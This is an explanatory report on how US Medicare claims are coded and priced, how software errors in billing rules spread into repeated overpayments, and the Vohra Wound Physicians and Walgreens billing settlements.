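# Automated medical billing and the accuracy of machine-read payment rules

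## How does a medical visit become a bill, and where does software apply the rules?

Medical billing is how hospitals, clinics and doctors get paid for care. In the United States, the provider usually sends the payer a claim, which describes the illness and treatment in standard codes. The payer may be a private insurer or a public programme such as Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. The payer applies its rules to the codes to decide whether to pay and how much, a decision called adjudication. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, Medicare alone pays more than a billion claims a year to more than 1.4 million providers through more than 20 payment systems (GAO, 2026).

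At that volume, software does nearly all the routine work. Providers use it to draft notes, choose codes and catch mistakes before the claim goes out. Payers use it to test the claim and compute the payment. Each program contains an interpretation of some written rule, which may come from a programmer, a statistical procedure or, increasingly, a language model. If the interpretation is wrong, the payment is wrong too, often without anyone seeing it happen.

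The examples in this section are two invented patients with traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly instead of through a private plan. A 74-year-old man spends four days in hospital with pneumonia. A 70-year-old woman sees her regular doctor about diabetes and high blood pressure. The doctor changes a prescription, records an electrocardiogram (ECG) and injects her painful right knee.

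### From the note to the claim

Both bills begin with a clinical note. The doctor writes it, or an ambient scribe (AI that listens to the visit) drafts it for the doctor to correct. Whether scribes raise bills is a separate dispute. Medical coders then read the note and the rest of the record and assign the codes. According to GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), tools that suggest codes for a coder to approve are already widespread, and newer tools can assign codes without a coder.

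Diagnosis codes come from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. For example, E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with 74,260 of these codes in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*. The official guidelines for using the codes depend on the setting. If a hospital doctor's final note reads "probable pneumonia", the coder codes pneumonia as though it were certain, but if an office doctor writes the same words, the coder may code only the symptom, such as a cough.

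The coder also needs procedure codes for the woman's visit, from the CPT set that the American Medical Association owns. The visit gets a code for its level, which depends either on how complex the doctor's decisions were or on the time spent. Two stable chronic illnesses and a change of prescription normally amount to moderate complexity, which means code 99214 for a returning patient. A simpler visit would be 99213, at a lower price. The injection and the ECG have their own codes. The coder then adds modifiers, two-character additions that change how a payer treats a code. Modifier 25 on the visit code shows that the visit was separate work from the injection, and RT on the injection code shows that the injection was in the right knee.

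The man's hospital claim lists one principal diagnosis, the condition chiefly responsible for the admission, followed by secondary diagnoses and any procedures. Hospitals report inpatient procedures in a separate code set. The claim also has a code for where he went after discharge, which can reduce the payment under Medicare's transfer rule. The doctors who treated him in the hospital submit their own claims.

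### What the payer's software checks

The claim travels electronically, often through a clearinghouse whose software checks that nothing is missing. It goes to a Medicare administrative contractor, one of the private firms that process claims for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The contractor checks it with claim edits, which are automatic tests that stop, change or flag a claim that breaks a coded rule. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes these checks.

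The contractor's system first confirms that the patient is enrolled, that the claim is complete and that its dates make sense. It then compares the claim with earlier ones and rejects exact duplicates. If the doctor had injected both of the woman's knees, the two lines would look like one service billed twice unless the modifiers RT and LT distinguished them. On a hospital claim, a bill-type code can mark the new claim as a correction, so that the system replaces the old one and does not pay again.

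The next checks are more than 4.5 million edits from the National Correct Coding Initiative, a CMS rule set for doctors' services, outpatient care and equipment. Some edits bar certain pairs of codes. If a coding tool had found both a full 12-lead ECG and a heart rhythm strip in the woman's note, an edit would screen out the strip, because it is part of the ECG. Other edits cap quantities and would catch, in MedPAC's example, a claim for trimming 13 toenails. A third group checks whether an add-on code accompanies the right primary code, and would catch a lower-spine disc removal billed with an add-on meant for work on the vertebra.

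The system also applies coverage policy, Medicare's written conditions for paying for a service. Where such a policy exists, an edit typically compares the diagnosis on the claim with the qualifying diagnoses. In all these steps the software compares codes with other codes, so it can detect an ECG billed with the wrong diagnosis but not one that nobody performed. Contractors can ask for the medical record, but they do so for only a small number of claims.

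By law, the contractor must pay a "clean" claim (one that has no errors and needs no further investigation) within 30 days or owe interest. MedPAC reports that in 2024 contractors initially denied 8 percent of claims under Part A (hospital and similar care) and 10 percent under Part B (doctors and outpatient care). Providers and patients can appeal denials through five levels.

### How one diagnosis changes the price of a hospital stay

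Medicare pays the man's hospital a set amount for his diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of stays that need similar resources, rather than paying for each test and each day. A program called a grouper assigns the stay to a DRG. *NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Pitkäranta, 2025) describes groupers as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same DRG. In its description, a grouper applies an ordered set of rules to the principal and secondary diagnoses, procedures, age, sex and other details of the stay to select a single group.

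The grouper places the man's stay among the respiratory diseases because his principal diagnosis is pneumonia. He had no operation, so it then assigns the stay to a medical group, simple pneumonia. Recent versions of the US classification divide that group into three tiers. DRG 195 is the lowest. DRG 194 requires a secondary diagnosis from Medicare's list of complications and comorbidities (CC), conditions that make a stay costlier. DRG 193 requires one from the list of major complications and comorbidities (MCC).

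Suppose his only secondary diagnosis is high blood pressure, which is on neither list. The stay falls into DRG 195. A code for low blood sodium, a CC, would move it to DRG 194. A code for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen, an MCC, would move it to DRG 193, and a second MCC would not change the DRG further. A secondary diagnosis does not count, however, if CMS has ruled it too closely related to the principal one. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) links to the complete lists of MCCs, CCs and exclusions, and to the relative weight of every DRG.

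Another program, the pricer, turns the DRG into dollars. Leaving aside extra payments for teaching and for hospitals with many poor patients, the main part of the sum is:

payment = base rate × (labour share × wage index + 1 − labour share) × DRG weight

The wage index measures local pay against the national average. For fiscal 2027, the labour share is 66 percent where the index is above 1.0 and 62 percent elsewhere, according to MHA's *CMS Releases FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*, a hospital association's summary. With illustrative figures of a $7,000 base rate, a wage index of 1.10, and weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 for the three tiers, the adjusted base rate is $7,462. The payments are then about $5,223, $6,716 and $9,701, so the respiratory failure code alone adds nearly $4,500.

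The hospital also receives a smaller payment for buildings and equipment, based on a federal rate of $540.03. Medicare adds an outlier payment only if the hospital's costs for the stay exceed the normal payment by more than a threshold, which MHA gives as $49,346, up 22 percent in a year.

Whether the man really had acute respiratory failure is a clinical question that depends on his oxygen readings and how hard he was working to breathe. The grouper has no access to either, so it uses the code without checking it. It can therefore apply its rules correctly and still produce a payment that the chart does not support.

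Many other countries pay hospitals in a similar way. Australia and Germany have their own DRG systems, and the Nordic countries share one, NordDRG, whose logic Pitkäranta describes as about twenty linked tables. Each Nordic country can switch groups on or off and change their weights, so hospitals in different Nordic countries can receive different amounts for the same kind of stay.

### The office price and the patient's share

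Medicare prices the woman's visit using its physician fee schedule, without a grouper. The schedule gives each procedure code separate values for the doctor's work, practice costs and malpractice insurance. The contractor's software adjusts each value for local costs, adds the three together and multiplies the total by a national dollar amount.

After adjudication, the contractor sends the provider an electronic statement of what it allowed, paid and refused, and the provider's billing software calculates what the patient owes. The woman generally pays 20 percent of the allowed amount once she has met her yearly deductible, so a higher visit level costs her money too. The man owes the same fixed deductible for a stay of this length in all three pneumonia tiers. An unsupported MCC on his claim would cost Medicare thousands of dollars but leave his bill unchanged, so he has little reason to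 notice it. Many patients have supplementary insurance that pays some or all of their share.

How much a doctor may charge also depends on the doctor's status with Medicare. Almost all physicians who treat Medicare patients accept its payment, plus the patient's share, as payment in full. According to MedPAC, those who do not may charge up to 115 percent of the Medicare amount, and the few who have left the programme may charge any amount.

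### Which rule prevails, and which version

The rules behind these steps come from several authors, and they do not carry equal force.

| Layer | Who writes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Prevails over everything below |
| Regulation | CMS, after public comment | Binds CMS, contractors and providers, unless it conflicts with the statute |
| National coverage policy | CMS | Binds all contractors and the judges who hear Medicare appeals |
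| Local coverage policy | One contractor | Applies in that contractor's area; appeal judges must give it weight but can depart from it |
| Agency manual | CMS | Instructs contractors; appeal judges can depart from it, as with local policy |
| Contract | Insurer and provider | Sets private prices and terms, within the law |
| Private payer policy | Insurer | Covers that insurer's claims, subject to law and contract |

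Coding guidelines are separate from this ladder. They determine which code correctly describes an illness or a service, but not whether a payer must pay for a correctly coded service. Federal law makes the ICD-10 guidelines part of the standard that all payers use. Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of Medicare, belongs in both halves of the table because its plans write their own policies but must follow Medicare's coverage policies first.

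The ranking matters for software because programmers tend to work from the lower layers, such as manual chapters and tables of edits, which are detailed and far easier to turn into code than a statute. If the manual departs from the law, a program can follow the manual exactly and still pay the wrong amount. CMS also cannot simply make new law at that level. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a change to hospital payments that the health department had posted on a website without first inviting public comment.

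Rules also expire, so the version that applies depends on the date of care. For a doctor's service, it is the version in force on the date of service, and for a hospital stay, it is normally the one in force on the day of discharge, regardless of when the claim is coded or processed. This protects both sides from retroactive changes, and the Medicare statute generally forbids CMS to apply new substantive rules to care already given.

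If the man entered hospital on 28 September 2026 and left on 2 October, the fiscal 2027 rules govern his whole stay. The *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* from IHA, another hospital association, confirms that these rules apply to discharges on or after 1 October. If he had left on 30 September, the hospital would have needed the previous grouper. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, counts 768 DRGs in the new version, down from 772, because CMS added 14 and deleted 18. Providers have a year to file a claim, so contractors must keep both versions running.

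Other parts of the rule set change on other dates. The correct-coding edits change every quarter and the CPT codes every January. CMS may also correct a rule after publishing it. It published the fiscal 2027 hospital rule on 4 August 2026 and a correction on 29 September, two days before the rule took effect, so a hospital that had loaded its tables in August had to check them again.

### Three kinds of tool

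Fixed rule engines carry out most of the steps described so far. Groupers, pricers and claim edits apply conditions that people wrote in advance, and a reviewer can trace each result to a particular rule. They fail when someone has encoded a rule wrongly, when they use an outdated table, or when the codes they receive are false. Because they are consistent, they repeat a mistake on every claim it affects.

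Statistical models rely on patterns in past claims. Medicare has used one such system, the Fraud Prevention System, since 2011. According to MedPAC, the system's models search for abnormal billing, rank the suspicious cases and pass them to investigators, and CMS uses the findings to write new edits. But these models detect unusual billing, which is not the same as improper billing. A clinic that treats exceptionally sick patients can look abnormal, while a false claim that resembles thousands of honest ones is not flagged. A model trained on past payment decisions also learns the errors in them, and it can become less accurate when the rules change.

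Language models can handle the free text of the note, which the other two cannot, but they can also misread it. Hou and colleagues trained several small models on the ICD-10 codes and examined 535 wrong codes from a sample of 200 clinical notes. For 42 percent of the wrong codes, nothing in the note supported the code. One note, for example, was coded for tobacco dependence but never mentioned smoking. For another 38 percent, the note described symptoms but lacked the measurements that the diagnosis requires. Another 12 percent broke coding rules, as when a model gave high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease separate codes although the guidelines require a combined one. The remaining 8 percent came from misreading context. In one such case, a model coded a patient as having cancer when the patient had a history of cervical cancer and no recurrence.

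Those models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the proportions are weak evidence about current systems. The types of error matter more, because later checks catch only some of them. Before training, the models often produced codes that do not exist, which a simple edit rejects. But the code for current cervical cancer is valid, so when a model assigns it wrongly, it will pass a completeness check and the grouper will accept it. GAO found few independent studies of commercial products. It repeats one developer's figure of more than 95 percent accuracy at a five-hospital system, and notes that some scribes keep no recording to check the note against.

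Payers are adopting AI too. In 2026, Medicare began a trial called WISeR in parts of six states. Technology companies in the trial use AI to check whether selected services meet Medicare's conditions, and they earn a percentage of the spending they prevent.

### What "improper payment" means

The official measure of error in this system is the improper payment rate. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) reports a rate of 6.55 percent for traditional Medicare, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66 percent the year before. Reviewers estimate the rate by examining a random sample of claims, about 37,500 in 2025, and judging whether Medicare paid each one properly.

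The figure includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and CMS states that it is "not a measure of fraud". It also includes payments that reviewers could not judge because the documentation was missing or insufficient. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, calls these "unknown payments". According to MedPAC, missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 68 percent of the improper payments in traditional Medicare. If the man's hospital failed to send his chart to the reviewers, its payment would count as improper even if he had pneumonia, the coder chose the right codes and the grouper put him in the right DRG.

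The rate also varies by type of provider. MedPAC reports 3.2 percent for hospitals paid by DRG, 8.4 percent for Part B providers and 24.2 percent for suppliers of medical equipment.

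## How does one misread rule become thousands of wrong charges?

The improper payment rate combines errors that arise in different ways. A coder who misreads one chart produces one wrong claim, while a programmer who misreads one rule produces a wrong claim for every case the mistake affects, for as long as the program is in use.

The woman's knee injection can illustrate how such an error leads to a wrong charge. CPT has one code for an ordinary injection into a large joint and a better-paid code for one in which the doctor guides the needle with ultrasound and keeps a recording. Suppose her doctor examined the knee with ultrasound, put the scanner away and then gave the injection, so the ordinary code is correct. Suppose also that an analyst at the company that supplies the clinic's coding software misread the rule as covering any visit with both an ultrasound scan and a joint injection,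 and a programmer encoded that reading. The program then picks the guided code whenever a note mentions both. The payer's edits pass the code because it is valid and the diagnosis is suitable, and the payer's software applies the correct price for a guided injection, even though the doctor didn't perform one.

Suppose Medicare allows $70 for the ordinary injection and $110 for the guided one (both figures are invented). The woman has met her deductible, so her 20 percent share rises from $14 to $22, and Medicare's share rises from $56 to $88. If the supplier's customers bill 5,000 injections this way, patients overpay by $40,000 and Medicare by $160,000.

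The last step is correcting the wrong charges, which may never happen. Fixing the program protects only later patients. Someone must still find the 5,000 old claims, correct them, return Medicare's money and refund $8 to each patient, or to the supplementary insurer that paid it.

Errors can enter at other points too. A programmer can understand a rule correctly but encode it wrongly, a hospital can enter a false billing code into a correct program, and a language model can register a changed fact but fail to adjust the payment.

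### Why software errors repeat, and who notices them

Human coders working through the same 5,000 notes would also make mistakes, but these would vary. One coder would misread a note and another would miss an injection. Some mistakes would raise the bill and others would lower it, so the wrong amounts would partly cancel out, whereas the program's errors all go in one direction and add up.

This also changes what a test can find. If coders make random errors on 2 percent of claims, a reviewer who checks a few hundred will probably find some. But if the program makes an error only when a claim includes both an injection and an ultrasound scan, a tester who runs it on a few hundred injections without a scan will find none. Once someone has found the fault, though, a search for that combination will turn up nearly every affected claim. Scattered human errors are harder to collect because the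 hospital has to reread the charts.

Whether anyone checks for an error depends largely on who is losing money. A provider's billing staff compare payments with what they expected and query the ones that are too low, but they have much less reason to query one that is too high. A patient who pays $8 too much is unlikely to know that a second injection code exists. Medicare loses the most, but nothing on the claim would trigger its edits. Providers therefore tend to complain about underpayments quickly, but it can take years for an auditor to find an overpayment.

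Wrong payments under Medicare's rule for patients who leave hospital early are unusually well documented. Federal auditors have examined them repeatedly since the early 2000s and traced many to specific software faults.

### How Medicare pays for an early discharge

Medicare pays a set amount for each DRG, so a hospital could save money by moving patients to a nursing facility early. Congress responded in 1997 with the post-acute-care transfer policy, under which Medicare pays for some of these shorter stays by the day.

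The regulation is 42 CFR 412.4, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Discharges and transfers*. It applies only to listed DRGs, and only if the patient goes on to certain kinds of care: a skilled nursing facility, a hospital outside the DRG system (such as a rehabilitation hospital), a hospice, or home health care that begins within three days of discharge. Medicare divides the full payment by the average stay for the DRG to get a daily rate. It pays twice the daily rate for the first day and the daily rate for each later day, up to the full payment:

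payment = the smaller of the full DRG payment and (full DRG payment ÷ average stay) × (days in hospital + 1)

The average is a geometric mean, which a few very long stays raise less than they would raise an ordinary average.

Suppose the full payment is $12,000 and the average stay is 6 days, so the daily rate is $2,000. A patient leaves for a nursing facility after 3 days. Medicare owes $4,000 for the first day and $2,000 for each of the other two, for a total of $8,000. The hospital reports the destination with a two-digit discharge status code, 03 for a skilled nursing facility or 01 for home. If it enters 01 instead of 03, Medicare pays the full $12,000, which is $4,000 too much, even if everything else on the claim is right.

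For a stay of 5 days, the formula already gives $12,000, so the wrong status code would not change the payment. A programmer who tested only stays of 5 days or more could not tell whether the transfer rule was working or missing.

Medicare has a special rule for some DRGs because so much of their cost falls on the first day. It pays half of the full amount plus half of what the ordinary formula gives. Under this rule, the same 3-day stay would bring the hospital $6,000 plus $4,000, or $10,000, so a program that applied the ordinary formula would underpay the hospital by $2,000.

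Under the statute, home care counts only if it relates to the condition that the hospital treated. The regulation mentions a written plan of care and the three-day limit but does not repeat the word "relates", so a programmer who worked from the regulation alone would reduce payments that the statute leaves at the full amount.

Hospitals also have a fair complaint that they are supposed to report facts they may never learn. Relias Media's *CMS proposal will increase DRGs covered by transfer rule*, an older trade article, describes families who turn down home care at discharge, feel overwhelmed two days later and ask the doctor to arrange it. This makes the hospital's "discharged home" code wrong, even if no one tells the hospital. CMS expects hospitals to code according to their discharge plan and to send a corrected bill if they learn that follow-on care took place.

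### The check that kept failing

Medicare's postacute care transfer policy had no automatic check for its first five years. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Compliance with Medicare's Postacute Care Transfer Policy for Fiscal Year 2000* (2003) estimated that Medicare overpaid hospitals by about $61 million that year. The office's *Review of Hospital Compliance With Medicare's Postacute Care Transfer Policy* (2005) estimated overpayments of $72.4 million for the next two years combined. The auditors matched "discharged home" claims with later claims for follow-on care, and 381 of the 400 they sampled had the wrong code. Some hospitals had high levels of both human and computer error, and some charts gave contradictory discharge destinations.

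In January 2004, CMS added edits to the Common Working File, the central system that all Medicare hospital claims pass through before payment. One edit rejects the hospital's "discharged home" claim if the nursing facility's claim arrives first. Another is supposed to cancel the hospital's claim and take back the whole payment if Medicare has already paid it. The hospital can then bill again with the right code. The hospital has an urgent reason to notice its mistake only when these edits work, but the patient owes the same deductible either way.

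At first, the edits worked well. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Compliance With Medicare's Postacute Care Transfer Policy* (2009) estimated overpayments of $21.0 million in fiscal 2003, $3.7 million in 2004 and $145,078 in 2005. The 2005 estimate is based on only six wrong claims in a sample of 50, but the number of suspicious claims also fell, from 11,822 to 922. The edits had missed 12 wrong claims in the sample, and the auditors could not work out why.

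The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Claims Subject to the Postacute Care Transfer Policy* (May 2014) explains some of the errors that led Medicare to overpay $19.5 million on 6,635 claims between January 2009 and September 2012. In 91 percent of those claims, the patient received home care after the hospital stay. The edit, an automated check on claims, counted two days after discharge instead of three. If a patient went home on 1 January and a nurse first visited on 4 January, the rule applied but the edit missed the claim. The edit also failed to recognise some home health agencies because it used an incomplete range of provider numbers. Some contractors also had not updated the address files that the system used to send them corrections. CMS fixed the day count in July 2013 and the number range in January 2014.

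The next audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Claims Subject to the Post-Acute-Care Transfer Policy*, published in November 2019 and covering 2016 to 2018, found $54.4 million in overpayments on 18,647 claims. According to CMS, the edits had flagged these claims correctly. But only one of the seven contractors that should have acted on the flags had adjusted most of its claims. Four said they had received no notices, one received them and did nothing, and one did not begin to act until April 2017. CMS disputed the four contractors' account but could not confirm that the notices had arrived because the claims were too old.

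That audit left out patients who were receiving home care before they entered hospital and resumed it afterwards, and the most expensive fault concerned these patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Edits and Oversight Caused Medicare to Overpay More Than $267 Million* (2020) explains the fault. A home health claim could cover up to 60 days of visits, each on its own line with its own date, but the edit compared only the first line with the date of discharge. Suppose a nurse visits on 3 January, the patient is then admitted to hospital and discharged on 5 January, and the nurse visits again on 6 January. The edit checks only the 3 January visit, which came before the discharge, so it misses the follow-on care. CMS had already revised this edit once; an earlier version used only the start date of the whole period of home care.

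By the auditors' estimate, this fault accounted for $218.8 million of the $267.1 million that Medicare overpaid in fiscal 2016 and 2017. The rest came from two condition codes, which a hospital can add to a claim to receive the full payment even though home care follows:

| Code | What the hospital asserts | Wrong claims in the sample | Estimated overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Home care did not start within three days | 30 of 30 | $7.3 million |
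| 42 | Home care was unrelated to the hospital stay | 59 of 60 | $40.9 million |

CMS could have compared code 43 with the visit dates in Medicare's own records, but it had no automated check for this. Code 42 is harder to check because whether home care relates to a hospital stay is a medical judgement, and only 2 of the 60 patients' records addressed it. A person who applies a misread rule by habit can repeat an error as uniformly as a program does. At one hospital, an employee had added code 42 to every claim she billed, as she had been trained to do in a previous job, and the hospital agreed to reprocess 274 claims.

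The sample also supports the point about who looks for errors, because it shows that hospitals were going back over claims that had paid them less. In 41 of the 147 wrongly paid claims, the hospital had originally billed correctly and later rebilled in a way that brought the full payment. That does not prove bad faith, since a hospital may sincerely have thought that the exception applied.

These error rates do not apply to all hospital claims, because the auditors sampled only claims that already looked doubtful. CMS replied that the overpayments were about 0.1 percent of inpatient payments in the period. Both figures can be right, because a fault can account for a tiny share of Medicare's spending and still cost about $3,000 on each of the 89,213 claims the auditors had identified as at risk.

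In April 2020, CMS changed the edit to use every line of the home health claim and added a check on code 43. But it refused to treat all home care within three days as related to the hospital stay, saying the statute requires a clinical judgement. The sample gave CMS some support. One patient had been admitted with pneumonia but resumed home care for trouble moving about, so the hospital was entitled to full payment. The auditors calculated that the simpler rule would have saved $46.6 million, about $5.6 million more than the overpayments they attributed to code 42. That extra money would have come from hospitals that were owed it, although the estimate depends on just two sampled claims. The inspector general's online page for *Inadequate Edits and Oversight Caused Medicare To Overpay More Than $267 Million* lists both edit repairs as carried out and three other recommendations as closed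 without action: the simpler rule, a review of the old code 42 claims and a search for hospitals that used the code unusually often.

### One system update and $39 million

The most recent audit in the series, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Improperly Paid Acute-Care Hospitals for Inpatient Claims* (2023), covers 2019 to 2022 and dates the failures to the month. It attributes the losses to the edit that should recover money after payment.

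| Period | State of the edit | Overpayments |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2019 | Generally working | Very small |
| October–November 2019 | Failing | About $2 million |
| December 2019–September 2020 | Improved, possibly after system updates | Very small |
| October 2020–March 2022 | Failing after a system update | $39.2 million |
| April–December 2022 | Repaired | About $200,000 |

In October 2020, CMS updated its claims system, and the edit, which had been working, stopped reading the DRG on hospital claims correctly. The transfer policy depends on the DRG, so the edit could no longer identify the claims to which the policy applied. This time the error came from a change elsewhere in the system, not from a misreading of the policy. Overpayments averaged about $2.2 million a month until the repair in April 2022 and about $22,000 a month afterwards, a fall of 99 percent.

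The total was $41,401,244 on 12,133 claims, or about $3,412 a claim. Some errors were much larger. One patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, spent four days in hospital on a breathing machine and then went to a skilled nursing facility. The hospital coded the patient as discharged home and received $38,783 instead of $15,896.

Hospitals entered these wrong codes, and the broken edit failed to catch them. Hospitals presumably made similar mistakes in the years when the edit worked, but Medicare rejected the claims or took the money back. The count of 12,133 therefore reflects scattered human errors that a single software fault let through.

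The inspector general's figures omit some errors. The auditors again excluded patients who resumed earlier home care. They also excluded claims that Medicare had already paid by the day, so they could not have found hospitals that were underpaid because they wrongly reported a transfer. The audits measured Medicare's losses, but there is no similar estimate for hospitals.

CMS agreed to recover the money and notify the hospitals. It said it was pleased that the edits were effective by the end of the period and that it has processes for finding and fixing faults in a complex system. The dates partly support this, because CMS made the repair in April 2022, before the audit began in July. But the fault had lasted 18 months before the repair, and the inspector general had already reported on that edit several times.

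### What deadlines do to late corrections

A Medicare contractor can reopen a payment decision for good cause within four years. After that, unless there was fraud, the payment normally stands even if everyone agrees it was wrong. The limit lets hospitals close their accounts, but it also lets them keep overpayments when a fault goes undetected for years. It can also prevent them from recovering underpayments.

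Because of the time limit on reopening claims, some of these overpayments can no longer be recovered. In its response to the 2014 audit, CMS pointed out that the 2009 claims were past the limit and that some 2010 claims were past it or soon would be. The 2020 audit also included claims that were already too old to reopen when it was published. The oldest claims had passed the limit while the auditors collected medical records and had reviewers read them.

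Most of the claims in the 2023 audit were still within the four-year limit when it was published that September, but those from the first failure, in October and November 2019, had only weeks or months left. The inspector general's web page for *Medicare Improperly Paid Acute-Care Hospitals for Inpatient Claims* lists recovering the money and notifying hospitals as not yet done, with an update due in September 2025. The limit for claims that Medicare paid in March 2022, the last month of the longer failure, ended in March 2026.

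Hospitals have a separate duty to look for and return overpayments going back six years. For a claim between four and six years old, Medicare may therefore depend on the overpaid hospital to find the error and return the money.

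## Which billing systems have overcharged or failed to pay, and why?

Medicare lost money when the transfer edits in its own software failed. Doctors' groups, pharmacies and state governments also run billing systems, and public records describe three of their failures in detail. The Justice Department accused Vohra Wound Physicians of setting its software to bill every procedure of one kind at the higher of two prices. At the pharmacy chain Walgreens, uncollected prescriptions disappeared from pharmacists' screens, but the paid claims for them were not reversed. North Carolina launched a new claims system before completing critical tests, and some doctors and hospitals went unpaid for months.

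### A default allegedly set for revenue

Vohra's doctors treat bedsores and other wounds in nursing homes across the United States. The company charges the homes nothing and bills Medicare and other payers. Much of the work is debridement, the removal of dead or unhealthy tissue. Medicare recognises two main kinds. In a surgical debridement, the doctor cuts out the dead tissue entirely and exposes healthy, bleeding tissue. In a selective debridement, for which Medicare pays less, the doctor scrapes dead tissue from the surface of the wound.

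Another rule made the difference larger. When Medicare pays a nursing facility a single sum for a patient's stay, that sum covers selective debridement, so an outside doctor must bill the facility for it. The sum never covers surgical debridement, so the doctor can always bill Medicare for that.

According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2025), Vohra encountered this rule during a software trial that began in late 2014. Its record software briefly offered doctors both surgical and selective debridement, and Medicare refused the selective claims or took back its payments. On 4 February 2015, the chief operating officer wrote to colleagues that the company could probably never bill Medicare for selective procedures. Two days later, Vohra removed the selective option. For the next eight years, doctors could record only "debridement", and the software billed all of it as surgical.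 To bill correctly, Vohra would have had to charge the nursing homes to which it had promised a free service.

The government also alleges that the software added false evidence to the chart. Doctors entered how much dead tissue a wound contained, but they had no field for how much they removed. The software recorded in the procedure note that all of it was removed, and selected codes to match. The basic surgical code covers the first 20 square centimetres, and an add-on code covers each further 20 or part of 20. One man's wound measured 90 square centimetres, all of it covered in dead tissue. The software coded one treatment as a basic code and four add-ons, although the doctor had not recorded how much tissue was removed. The government counts more than 170,000 add-on claims to Medicare.

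The third allegation concerns modifier 25, which marks a visit as work separate from a procedure. The price of a surgical debridement includes an examination, so Medicare's correct-coding edits reject a visit charge billed with it unless the claim has this modifier. Vohra's software required doctors to enter a note on each of the patient's other wounds until that wound healed. Any such note produced a visit charge with modifier 25, even if the wound had not changed for weeks. In June 2016, the founder, Ameet Vohra, wrote that "the drs cannot stop" these charges. In 2019, the company hired an outside expert, who reviewed 2,201 visit claims and found the modifier wrongly used in 30.85 percent of them. The Department of Justice alleges that senior managers received this result but did not return any money or take immediate steps to correct the software.

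An auditor who asked for the chart would have found sentences supplied by the software, such as one about "clean surgical technique". In 2019, a nursing home administrator complained about a recorded debridement and anaesthetic that a patient and a nurse both said had not happened. The doctor replied that she had debrided the wound, perhaps with the edge of a ruler, but could not remember whether she had used an anaesthetic ointment. She said the software forced her to choose one. Vohra found no compliance problem.

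The government therefore drew partly on evidence from outside the company's records. In January 2024, staff who did not work for Vohra photographed one patient's wound the day before and the day after a billed muscle-deep debridement, and the skin was intact in both pictures. Some numbers in the charts also made little sense. According to one patient's records, a doctor surgically removed 0.02 square centimetres of tissue, an area smaller than a grain of sand, from a toe every week for seven weeks.

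The photographs date from after April 2023, when Vohra, by then under government scrutiny, restored the selective option. Doctors who chose it had to pick a reason for not operating, and they could not use it for patients whose facility received the single payment. Besides the software, the alleged scheme involved pressure on doctors. The company's target for the share of wounds with dead tissue that doctors should debride rose from 60 percent to 91 percent between 2016 and 2020, and managers threatened to replace doctors who brought in too little revenue per patient. Some of the disputed claims may have resulted more from that pressure than from the software.

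Vohra Wound Physicians replied in April 2025 that the case was largely about ambiguous billing codes and different views of treatment. It said its doctors had used their own judgement and the complaint contained factual errors about the software. It also said it had repeatedly asked the government and Medicare's contractors for guidance since receiving a subpoena in February 2018.

Ambiguous codes could explain disagreements about particular wounds. They explain less well why the software gave the same answer for every wound, especially since the company's own guide from the 2014 trial distinguished the two procedures. A single option would have been accurate if the doctors performed only surgical debridements. The government says Vohra's training videos taught doctors to leave healthy tissue and often some dead tissue behind, which describes selective debridement. No court has ruled on the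 dispute.

Vohra Wound Physicians and its owner settled for $45 million in November 2025. The terms, described in the Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M to Settle*, include five years of oversight, during which an independent reviewer must examine the company's billing claims and health software. The department states that the accusations resolved by the settlement are "allegations only". Vohra still disputes them and says the settlement concerns a small fraction of its past services and revenue. It told Becker's Hospital Review that settling was the "most responsible choice" for its finances and its patients' care.

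### A missing reversal

A pharmacy typically bills the payer when it fills a prescription, before the customer picks it up. If the customer never picks it up, the pharmacy must reverse the claim, which cancels it and returns the money. Federal law requires a provider to return an overpayment from Medicare or Medicaid (the joint federal and state insurance for people with low incomes) within 60 days of identifying it.

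The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Walgreens, signed in 2024, gives the government's account of how the chain failed to do this. Walgreens designed its pharmacy software in about 1994 and, to save storage space on the stores' servers, set it to clear out any prescription that staff had neither sold nor deleted within 29 days. The software labelled these prescriptions "unaccounted-for" and moved them to a central server. Pharmacists could no longer see them in their work queue, and Walgreens had no separate process for reviewing the central list, so nobody reversed the claims.

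Staff could reverse a claim only while they could see the prescription, and a decision about storage removed it from their view. This fault could occur without anyone misreading a payment rule. Ordinary checks of codes and prices would have missed it because each claim could be correct on the day the pharmacy sent it. To find it, a tester would have had to leave a prescription uncollected for a month and then check whether the claim had been reversed.

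Steven Turck, a former Walgreens pharmacy manager, filed a sealed whistleblower suit in April 2019. In January 2020, the company's compliance department reported the overpayments to the health department's inspector general, as an unrelated agreement required. The suit was under seal, so the order of events does not prove that it prompted the report. Walgreens then changed the software in all its stores and refunded $66.3 million. The settlement, which covers June 2013 to May 2020, came to $97.8 million, made up of the refund and an additional payment of $31.5 million.

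The government contends that Walgreens submitted the claims knowingly. Walgreens admitted no liability. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Walgreens Paying $106.8 Million to Settle Prescription Billing Fraud Charges* (2024), it blamed "a software error" that affected "a relatively small number of prescriptions". The agreement does not give the number, so outsiders can judge the scale only from the dollar amount. Even if software caused the overbilling, the government can still argue that Walgreens knew, or should have known, what the software was doing.

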